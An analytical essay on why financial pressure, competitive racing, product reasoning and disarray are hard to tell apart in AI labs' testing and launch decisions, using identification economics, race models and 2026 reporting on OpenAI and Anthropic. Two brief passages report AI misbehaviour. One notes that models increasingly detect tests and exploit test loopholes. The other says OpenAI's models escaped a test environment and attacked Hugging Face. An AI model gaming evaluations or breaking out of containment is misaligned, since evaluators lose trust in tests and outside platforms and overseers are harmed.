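# Why financial pressure, competitive racing and product reasoning are hard to tell apart in AI lab decisions

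## What do outsiders see, and what are they trying to explain?

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent firms, while Google DeepMind belongs to Google. Before a launch, a lab usually tests the new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It usually also publishes a safety report, called a system card or model card, that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Journalists, researchers and officials look at the timing and thoroughness of this work for signs of how a lab weighs safety against its other goals. This is hard to judge because very different pressures can lead to the same conduct.

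Suppose a lab gives its testers eight days with a new model, then launches it and publishes the safety report five weeks later. Perhaps the lab needed revenue, or a success to show investors before a funding round closed. Perhaps its managers had heard that a rival would launch the same week. The model may have been a modest update of one already on sale, and staff thought eight days was enough to check it. Or the launch team and the people writing the report may have worked to different schedules without noticing. Critics made complaints of this general kind about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the launch and report dates alone, since a need for cash and a fear of rivals both give a lab reason to hurry, and a small update makes waiting seem pointless.

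### From a trained model to a release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. In post-training, staff then refine it for particular tasks and shape how it behaves. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training. Staff can go on changing a model while testers are at work, so it has no clear finishing date, and a tester may spend two weeks on a version that differs from the one customers get. The length of a reported testing period, such as eight days, therefore depends on where someone chose to start counting.

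Testing overlaps with this work. Many labs now have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. The lab's own staff run most of the tests, sometimes alongside outside evaluators. Bengio and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The number of days spent testing is therefore a crude measure of care, since a month of tests that the model can detect may reveal less than a week of good ones.

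Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or release it with extra safeguards. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to models they released after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards can include filtering certain requests, monitoring accounts more closely or limiting who gets access. For some launches, the company may set the date first and fit the tests into the remaining weeks. Outsiders rarely learn whether a company set the date before or after testing.

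| Step | What an outsider can see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Little, apart from large purchases of computing power | Start and end dates, failed runs, costs |
| Testing | The safety report, sometimes an outside evaluator's account | Test logs, hours spent, tests that staff dropped |
| Decision | The lab's stated reasons | Internal deadlines, dissent, cash forecasts, what managers had heard about rivals |
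| Launch | The date, the price, who gets access | Earlier dates that staff proposed and gave up |
| After launch | Updates, late reports, public incidents | Known faults and plans to fix them |

Some of the normally hidden information in the right-hand column does get out, through leaks, lawsuits and the papers a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 4 December that OpenAI had fallen behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. But this doesn't show whether anyone raised the shortfall when discussing a launch date. Leaked documents may also give a partial picture, since the person leaking them has usually chosen which ones to release.

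### Four motives

Financial pressure is a need to raise, earn or save money soon that changes what a lab decides, whether or not the lab is close to running out of cash. Competitive racing means acting sooner or with less care because a rival might get there first or pull further ahead. Product reasoning means judging a release on its ordinary merits, such as how small an update is, what users need and what staff can fix after launch. Organisational disarray is poor planning, unclear responsibility and missed handovers that produce an outcome nobody chose. Disarray isn't a motive, but it belongs with the others because observers who leave it out will mistake its results, such as a late document, for deliberate choices.

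The economics of accidents supports separating financial pressure from competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an article on insuring AI developers, starts from an ideal firm that takes precautions up to the point where one more would cost society as much as it is worth. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, then lists what pushes real firms away from that point, with separate entries for competition, financial distress and behavioural biases such as overconfidence. Another entry is judgment-proofness, the legal term for being too poor to pay for the harm one might cause. A judgment-proof firm has less reason to prevent harm, even if it has no urgent need for cash.

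Trout's list helps define the four terms. Financial pressure is broader than financial distress, because a rich lab can also feel it if it has promised investors fast growth. Overconfidence is not a separate category. A lab whose staff sincerely but wrongly believe that eight days is enough is still engaged in product reasoning, even if the reasoning is bad. Financial pressure can push a decision toward more care or less. Trout allows for distortions that lead to too much precaution as well as too little, and a lab might plausibly put off a risky launch because a public failure would spoil a coming share sale.

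### Motive, cause and stated reason

People arguing about a launch tend to confuse three questions: what the decision-makers had in mind, what made the difference to the outcome, and what reason the lab gave.

People's motives for a decision may differ from its causes. A head of product may badly want to beat a rival to market, but this motive has no effect if the lab would have launched on the same day anyway because the tests had ended and a large customer was waiting. At another lab, the finance department may have cut the testing team's budget a year before the launch. Nobody at the launch meeting mentions money or thinks about it, but the team has fewer people and finishes what it can in eight days. Financial pressure has therefore shortened the tests. Someone who searched the emails from the month of each launch would find the first lab's wish to beat its rival but miss the second lab's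 budget cut.

The usual way to test whether a pressure caused a decision is to ask whether the lab would have made the same decision without it. This works badly when either of two pressures would have been enough on its own. A lab that launches early might have done so to beat its rival even if it had no need for cash, and for the cash even if it had no rival. The test then implies that neither pressure caused the early launch, which cannot be right if the lab would have waited without either. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It helps to consider the pressures together as well as separately, and to be exact about which outcome is being explained. For example, fear of a rival might explain why a launch came in March instead of May, while a thin budget might explain why testers had eight days instead of twenty.

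A lab's stated reason can be true, false, or true but irrelevant to the decision. For example, a lab might correctly describe a model as a small update when it would have rushed out a large one too. An exchange in November 2026 included both private doubts from employees and public reasons from their companies. 刘 (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (roughly, "Models too strong to release?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recounted a media report that drew on more than 20 insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, many employees no longer felt sure that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some worried that their leaders might put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company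 does not make it safe, but that Anthropic might slow development or hold models back, and had recently delayed pretraining one model to strengthen safeguards.

These statements can all be true. Leaders can adopt stricter rules in good faith while their staff doubt that the rules will hold under commercial pressure. 刘's readers learned of this worry second-hand and without names, and it concerns what leaders might do, so it is weak evidence about why any particular model was released when it was.

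The phrase "the lab's motive" is shorthand, because a lab is many people with different duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its share sale, is unusually explicit about this. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and employees have a class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

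Because many people are involved in a decision, one launch can have several real motives. A safety lead may agree to it because the tests found no problems, while the head of finance presses for it because the quarter is about to end. The company itself may not have a single motive. We can still ask whose objection would have stopped the launch, and whether that person would have objected if there had been no financial pressure or no rival.

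### Money and rivalry in late 2026

Labs need vast numbers of specialised computers to train and run these models, and they promise to pay for them years ahead. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November, almost all of it for computing. The company's revenue for the third quarter was $17.0 billion, about twelve times its level a year earlier. At that quarter's pace, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, although they are spread over roughly two decades and revenue is still rising.

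Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than the company has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that around 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

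Yet the company has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz put its holdings at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. In November, Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share sale at $83 a share and was selling 956 million of the shares itself, for about $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that the price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Even the third quarter's operating loss of $567 million does not fit well with a need for cash. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. A firm short of cash would be unlikely to pay extra for computing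 at short notice. If Anthropic is under financial pressure, the pressure comes from promises about later years.

OpenAI is private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and investor papers. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, a July presentation put its planned spending on computing at $856 billion, up from the $600 billion it had given investors in February. The same presentation put its projected cash burn at $278 billion, an improvement on earlier projections. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion. By early December, it had cut the target to $20 billion, secured about $11 billion, and pushed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. These last figures come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, which summarises a Financial Times report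 based on six people familiar with the fundraising.

Falling share prices have made new money harder to raise. Between 6 October and 20 November, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 47.5% of their value and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's missed targets, Nvidia's shares fell nearly another 8%. Google is under less strain because it can fund its lab from the profits of its other businesses, so it takes stronger evidence to attribute a hurried Google launch to a need for cash.

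The two independent labs also compete for the same customers. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August, while OpenAI's losses widened. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most of its revenue comes from business customers, the market where it competes with Anthropic, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Losing a large customer to Anthropic therefore both reduces OpenAI's revenue and strengthens a competitor. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making a similar connection, claiming that the business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. He also calls such filings mostly boilerplate, so the claim is weak evidence of what motivates people at the company day to day.

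Leading labs now release new models so often that almost any launch falls within weeks of a rival's, so close timing proves little. Yicai, the outlet that published 刘, reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed to sell its shares. OpenAI may have wanted to draw attention away from a competitor, or to gain the sales volume it needed to meet its revenue targets. It may also have found a cheaper way to run the model and passed on the saving on a date it had chosen weeks earlier.

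## Why do different motives produce the same decision?

OpenAI cut its price on the day Anthropic filed to sell shares, and at least three plausible explanations fit both the price and the date. Economists use the term observational equivalence for cases where two explanations predict the same observable data, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. Identification means finding data or a comparison for which rival explanations predict different things. Both terms come from work on ordinary markets, where the difficulty is easiest to see.

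### Supply, demand and a prankster

An economist who studies a market usually has a list of past prices and quantities. Each entry records a deal that both buyers and sellers accepted, so it's easy to mistake a supply curve for a demand curve. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Philip Wright with noticing this problem in 1915. Demand for pig iron had shifted over time, and each shift had moved the market to another point on the supply curve. The figures therefore traced the supply curve, but they looked like a demand curve that sloped upward, as if buyers wanted more iron when it cost more.

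Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, explained why more data of the same sort may not help. To put numbers on his example, suppose that demand falls by two units for every extra dollar on the price, while supply rises by one unit. A prankster who knows this adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. In this blend, demand falls by only one unit per dollar. But every recorded price and quantity satisfies both true equations, so it satisfies the blend too. The prankster can make a false supply equation in the same way. As long as the false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, no number of observations will show that they are false.

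Koopmans's solution was to include rainfall in the supply equation. Rain changes how much of a crop farmers can sell but, he assumed, not how much people want to buy at a given price. Any blend of the two equations then includes rainfall, so economists can tell it from the true demand equation, which they can work out with enough data. They still can't work out the supply equation, because it includes rainfall too and a blend could pass for it. The method also depends on rain really affecting supply and on the market having no effect on the rain.

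The economics dictionary entry *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) gives a simpler example. If we know only that the difference between two numbers is 5, the numbers could be 5 and 0, 12 and 7, or infinitely many other pairs. The entry defines a quantity as identifiable if all the explanations that fit the data equally well give it the same value, so only the difference is identifiable here. A lab's testing period raises the same problem, except that the known quantity is a sum instead of a difference.

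### A model of when testing stops

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a lab is testing a new model. Testing finds the obvious faults in the early weeks and fewer faults later, so each extra week is worth less than the last. After t weeks, one more week is worth 12/t million dollars to the lab in avoided harm, repairs and embarrassment. That is $12 million after one week, $4 million after three weeks and $2 million after six.

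The delay cost is everything a lab expects to lose by waiting one more week before release. In this model it has a cash part (income or investment that arrives late), a rival part (ground lost to a competitor) and a product part (what users go without, and what staff would have learned from real use). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made an early split of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They listed the money and staff time that careful development takes, the possible loss of a first-mover advantage, and the revenue a company gives up when it declines to build a risky product. They also warned that being first may bring no advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The rival part can therefore be close to zero even in a crowded market.

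The lab keeps testing while another week is worth more than it costs, and stops when the two are equal:

12/t = cash part + rival part + product part

Suppose the number of weeks a lab spends testing is 12 divided by its weekly delay cost in millions of dollars. A delay cost of $2 million a week gives six weeks of testing, and $4 million gives three. Even an outsider who knew this rule and saw the lab test for three weeks could work out only the total delay cost of $4 million a week. The need for cash could account for $3 million of that, with the rival and the product accounting for $0.5 million each, or the largest share could come from the rival or the product instead. The lab tests for three weeks in every case, so watching a hundred launches under the same conditions would not help the outsider tell them apart.

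The outsider can still conclude that no part is above $4 million, as long as no part is below zero. Lewbel calls this set identification, meaning that the evidence rules out some values but leaves more than one possible. The limit fails if a part can be negative, as the cash part would be for a lab that wants to avoid a public failure before a share sale. That lab might have a cash part of −$1 million, a rival part of $4.5 million and a product part of $0.5 million, which also add up to $4 million.

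### Small updates and late starts

Outsiders rarely know the 12 either. Suppose the new model is a small update of one the lab has already tested and sold, so there is half as much to find. Another week is then worth 6/t million dollars, and with the delay cost still at $2 million, the lab stops after three weeks. From the length of testing, an outsider can infer only the ratio of how much there is to find to the cost of waiting. A critic who thinks pressure on the lab has doubled and a defender who thinks the model is half as new both predict three weeks. To decide between them, an outsider would need separate evidence of how much the model had changed.

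Or suppose that the AI model is entirely new and the lab planned six weeks of testing, but the testers received it three weeks late and nobody moved the launch date. After three weeks of testing, another week is worth $4 million and costs $2 million, so the lab would gain by waiting. By launching on the planned date, it gives up about $2.3 million. An outsider who assumes that the lab deliberately stopped testing at three weeks will calculate a delay cost of $4 million, twice the true figure, and then look for the pressure behind it. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment, and here the outsider's mistake is to model a late handover as a deliberate decision.

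| Lab | Worth of another week ($m) | Cash part | Rival part | Product part | Weeks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 12/t | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Short of cash | 12/t | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Afraid of a rival | 12/t | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Eager to serve users | 12/t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Small update | 6/t | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Late start | 12/t | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 (planned 6) |

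### Why money and rivalry move together

Separating the parts of the delay cost takes an event like Koopmans's rain, which changes one part and leaves the others alone. Suppose the main rival announces that its own launch has slipped by several months, and the rival part drops to zero. For the lab that was afraid of a rival, the delay cost falls from $4 million to $1 million, and testing stretches to twelve weeks. For the lab that was short of cash, it falls only to $3.5 million, and testing lasts about three and a half weeks. An outsider can now tell the two labs apart by how long they test.

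However, a rival's trouble probably affects a lab's funding too. Investors choose between labs, so they may return to this one when its competitor is struggling. If the cash part also falls from $3 million to $2 million, the lab that was short of cash has a delay cost of $2.5 million and tests for almost five weeks. An outsider who attributes the whole change to the rival will estimate the rival part at $1.5 million, three times its true size.

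Some evidence suggests that investors do behave this way. In July 2026, Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* covered the market for shares that employees and early investors sell before a company goes public. Dave McClure, whose firm buys such shares, said demand for OpenAI's had dropped sharply early in the second quarter. His reasons included slower growth, departing executives, a lawsuit and Anthropic "racing past them". Demand recovered after OpenAI released well-received new models and its coding agent Codex did well. By July, traders valued the company at $933 billion, 20% more than three months earlier, although Anthropic still had five buyers for every two that OpenAI had. In September, Fortune (2026) again found far more demand for Anthropic's shares than for OpenAI's.

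This evidence comes mostly from people who trade the shares, and some of them were buying OpenAI only because it had become the cheaper of the two. The money from these sales also goes to the sellers, not the lab. But a lab that plans to issue new shares has a reason to care what buyers will pay for existing ones, so a launch that users like can help it raise money, whatever the reason for the launch.

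Money also helps a lab to race. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) studied patent races between drug companies, using US patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. Firms were more likely to win when they held more cash and assets before the race and when their rivals held less. Drug patents are very different from language models, but AI labs have at least as clear a use for cash because they need computing power. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has already committed to buy. If a lab falls behind a rival, investors may offer it less money, so it can afford less computing power and may fall further behind.

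Two of the common reasons Lewbel gives for failed identification apply here. One is collinearity, where two possible causes rise and fall together so closely that no statistical method can separate their effects. If every lab that fell behind also ran short of money, we could not tell which of the two had shortened the tests, even with data from a thousand launches. The other is simultaneity, where two things determine each other, as price and quantity do in a market. Randomisation prevents simultaneity, but funding crises are not randomly assigned to AI labs.

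Some of the overlap arises because the same revenue can be classified under any of the three motives. Suppose a lab launches early because "users want it", and the user is a software company ready to pay $1 million a week. The company gets a tool it needs, which sounds like product reasoning. The lab gets revenue, which points to financial pressure if it has bills to pay. If the lab waits, the customer may sign with a competitor, so the launch could also be competitive racing. Full access to the lab's accounts would not show which classification is right. An analyst has to choose a rule, such as counting the money under competitive racing only if the customer would otherwise have left, and apply it consistently.

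### When there is no single motive

It makes sense to look for one main motive when one part of the delay cost is much larger than the others. Take the lab whose cash part is $3 million and whose other two parts are $0.5 million each. It would have tested for twelve weeks without its need for cash, but only about three and a half without its rival, so it is broadly right to say that this lab hurried for money.

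Suppose a lab has $1.5 million from cash, $1.5 million from a rival and $1 million from the product. It too tests for three weeks. If the need for cash disappears, it tests for 4.8 weeks, and if the rival then disappears, it tests for twelve. Cash accounts for 1.8 of the nine extra weeks, or 20%, and rivalry for the other 80%. But if the rival disappears first, cash accounts for 80%. Neither order is more correct. An analyst can average the two results and assign half to each motive, but that split is a convention, not a fact about the lab. A narrower question still has a definite answer, such as how much longer the lab would have tested if it had not needed the cash and nothing else had changed.

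A decision also has no single true motive when one pressure produced another. If a rival's success frightened investors and the lab then cut tests because it was short of cash, "rivalry" and "money" are both correct explanations, since they describe earlier and later steps in the same chain. Some organisations also have mixed motives by design, such as Anthropic, which has a legal duty to weigh profit against other interests.

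Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They did so to study a kind of worst case, but did not find the assumption plausible, because these companies are run and staffed by people who care about the effects of their products. They added that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. Working at OpenAI gave them a reason to think well of AI companies, but even so, anyone who assumes a single motive will explain every decision by it.

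### What models of the race measure

Early models of AI competition had this limitation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

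In a model of an AI race, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding the winner, and e is how much each team dislikes another team winning. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

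This model has no investors, customers or bills, so every cut in safety counts as racing. Even so, different situations lead to the same behaviour. Two teams that choose a safety level of one half could be bitter enemies (μ and e both 1), or half as hostile (μ and e both 0.5) in a field where cutting corners does more to help a team win. Later work also focuses on rivalry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, argues that fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting even when a catastrophe would hit everyone.

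In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the incentive to race into parts and quantifies each. The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Devoting more shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it.

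Gan then asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it, and calls this amount the hurdle. If a common rule slowed all the labs equally, they would lose only by receiving their profits later. The hurdle would then equal the rate at which they discount the future, r, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The hurdle for a lab that chooses its own speed is higher:

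hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, κ (kappa) measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. Gan uses N = 3, κ = 0.075 per month and π = 0.5.

| Part of the hurdle | Why it makes a lab hurry | Size (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Profits that come later are worth less | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard | Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds | 0.50 |
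| Contest | A head start takes winning odds from rivals | 7.5 |
| Total | | about 8.3 |

The total is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%. If Gan removes the contest but keeps the shared hazard, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the two risks. If he removes the shared hazard first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

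The order of removal matters here because Gan's two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will give up more safety for the same chance at the prize, so removing either force slows the race a great deal. In the testing example, order mattered because either cash or rivalry could keep the tests fairly short by itself. The split also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first, 20% if he removes it second and 44% on average, so the shared hazard becomes the larger part.

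The calibration does support the claim that if a month of delay reduced the danger by 8.3%, discounting and the shared hazard could not explain why labs would still refuse to wait, because together they come to only 0.75%. In this model, only the contest is left to explain it. But Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and set κ at the value that makes them do so. He did not measure the 7.5% at any company. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the result an illustrative scenario. The fit also determines only the product of κ and π, so a prize half as large that depended twice as much on speed would give the same 7.5%.

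Financial pressure hardly enters the model. A discount rate of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, suits a patient firm, and a lab that needed cash soon would presumably use a higher one. At 1% a month, discounting and the shared hazard would come to 3%, and the same racing speed would leave about 5.3% for the contest. A need for cash could replace part of the contest without visibly changing how fast the labs went. Gan also leaves customer income out of what the labs are trying to maximise and fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, so the model cannot explain why a lab would shorten a particular test. And because the prize is commercial, the contest part is the same for a lab that wants the prize in order to repay investors as for one that wants it in order to beat a competitor.

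## What would each motive predict that the others would not?

Any of the three motives could make a lab hurry, but they at least sometimes predict different decisions about which tests to drop, what else to cut and when to slow down again.

### Slow checks and expensive checks

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a lab could run two more checks before a launch. One is a large automated test that costs $3 million in computing and takes two days. The other is a review by an outside expert that costs $20,000 and takes three weeks. The lab thinks each check is worth $6 million.

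Racing predicts that a lab will cut slow checks even if they are cheap, while financial pressure predicts that it will cut expensive checks even if they are quick. If the lab is racing and each week of delay costs it $4 million, the review costs about $12 million, nearly all of it from delay, and the automated test costs about $4.1 million. The lab therefore runs the test and drops the review. If instead no rival is close and a week of delay costs only $1 million, but the lab is so short of funds that it counts every dollar it spends as three, the test costs the equivalent of $9.3 million and the review $3.1 million. In that case, the lab keeps the review and drops the test.

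But if a lab needs income soon, perhaps because a funding round depends on the launch, delay can cost it $4 million a week even when no rival is close. It will then drop the slow review, just as a racing lab would. The expensive, quick test is therefore more useful to watch, since a racing lab has good reason to keep it. However, outsiders would need to know which checks the lab considered and rejected, and safety reports mostly describe the checks it ran.

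### Signs of a need for money

Financial pressure predicts that a company will make cuts elsewhere at the same time as it cuts its safety team, because it probably won't look for all the savings in one place. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, which was losing roughly $1 million a day according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. It also scaled back its plans for shopping. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that the week before the announcement, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told employees to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users.

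A loss of $1 million a day is small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI plans to spend on computing, so these cuts may not be mainly about saving money, even if they look that way. Before the announcement, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) mentions capital, chips and competition from Anthropic and Google, and says every leading lab was short of processing power. A cut to travel or office space would be clearer evidence of financial pressure, because neither can help a lab train a model.

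Financial pressure also predicts that a lab will seek revenue from its products early. By March OpenAI was testing advertisements in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT, which Axios describes as a move to impress potential investors. But free users cost money to serve, so even a lab with no urgent need for cash might eventually add advertisements. It would help to know whether OpenAI introduced them earlier than it had planned.

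A lab that cut tests because it was short of money should restore them when it gets more. This may take months if the testers have left. New money also buys chips, which can put the lab ahead of a rival and ease the pressure of the race too.

A reorganisation in July 2026 is harder to classify. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company described the change as streamlining before a share sale. OpenAI then disputed the report, saying the team still existed and the leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change can't have saved much in salaries. It may have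 been ordinary management. If no single team now has the whole picture, as Constantin argues, the change could also lead to missed handovers.

### Signs of a race

Competitive racing predicts that a lab's plans will change when a rival's do. In December 2025, after Google released its model Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that he postponed advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, all of which OpenAI had been counting on for revenue. A lab in urgent need of cash would be unlikely to delay them, so the code red fits racing better than financial pressure.

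Money may still have mattered. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google's models overtaking OpenAI's would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers. OpenAI may have given up income in the short term to protect income later. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave a more ordinary explanation, saying that many businesses occasionally do this to sharpen their focus (Fortune, 2025). That may be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI did it just after Google's launch.

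OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Simo denied that the code red had determined the date, though she said it had helped with the release. Executives said customers had been trying the model for several weeks. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. So the code red probably didn't cause OpenAI to build the model, but it could have brought the launch forward. To find out, one would need the launch date OpenAI had planned before Gemini 3 appeared. A change to that plan would be much stronger evidence than a match between two launch dates.

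A lab driven by competition should also ease off when its rival becomes less of a threat. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than Altman feared and that OpenAI hoped to end the code red in January. But OpenAI had planned from the start for the code red to last eight weeks and end in late January, so ending it on schedule would be weaker evidence of racing than ending it early.

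Not every racing lab slows down when a rival does. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan adds that their response depends on how the prize works. A lab might even speed up to turn a rival's delay into a lasting lead. So if a lab doesn't slow down, that is only weak evidence that it isn't racing.

A lab can also race without needing the money. *Racing to Release* (2026), a study of models shared on Hugging Face, finds that when a model is released may affect its recognition as much as its potential does. Gan predicts that racing would stop if every lab published its findings at once, since no lab could get ahead. But developers on Hugging Face still compete for attention even though they share their models.

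### Signs of ordinary judgement and of disarray

Product reasoning predicts that a lab will test large updates for longer than small ones, whatever its rivals or investors are doing. Checking this requires comparing several launches and measuring the size of each update. Version numbers are a poor measure, and benchmark results can differ enough that a lab's critics and defenders could each find one that supports their view. The step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 sounds small, and the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software development, was less than five percentage points. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented the new model as the company's most capable series yet for professional knowledge work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, which had come out in August.

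A lab that reasons this way should also be most careful about faults that it can't repair after launch. OpenAI's general approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", is to release models, look for problems and improve the safeguards. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and criticised the approach in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him calling it trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He was objecting to the reasoning, which people at OpenAI may still hold sincerely. Robinson also complained that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That complaint fits both racing and a need for revenue.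 OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

If a lab follows rules it wrote well before a launch, that is good evidence of product reasoning, because the lab can't have invented them to excuse that launch. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began introducing a process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anyone who learns of a later lapse can ask whether staff followed that process. But a lab that expects to be in a hurry can write loose rules in advance, so the strictness of the rules matters as well as their date.

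Organisational disarray predicts mistakes that don't consistently favour the lab. A safety report might give two different dates for the same test, or leave out a result that would have made the model look safer. A finished report might sit unpublished for a week because nobody was responsible for posting it. Rushing for any reason also causes mistakes, and a team that has lost staff will miss more handovers. But a disorganised lab should make similar mistakes in work that isn't rushed.

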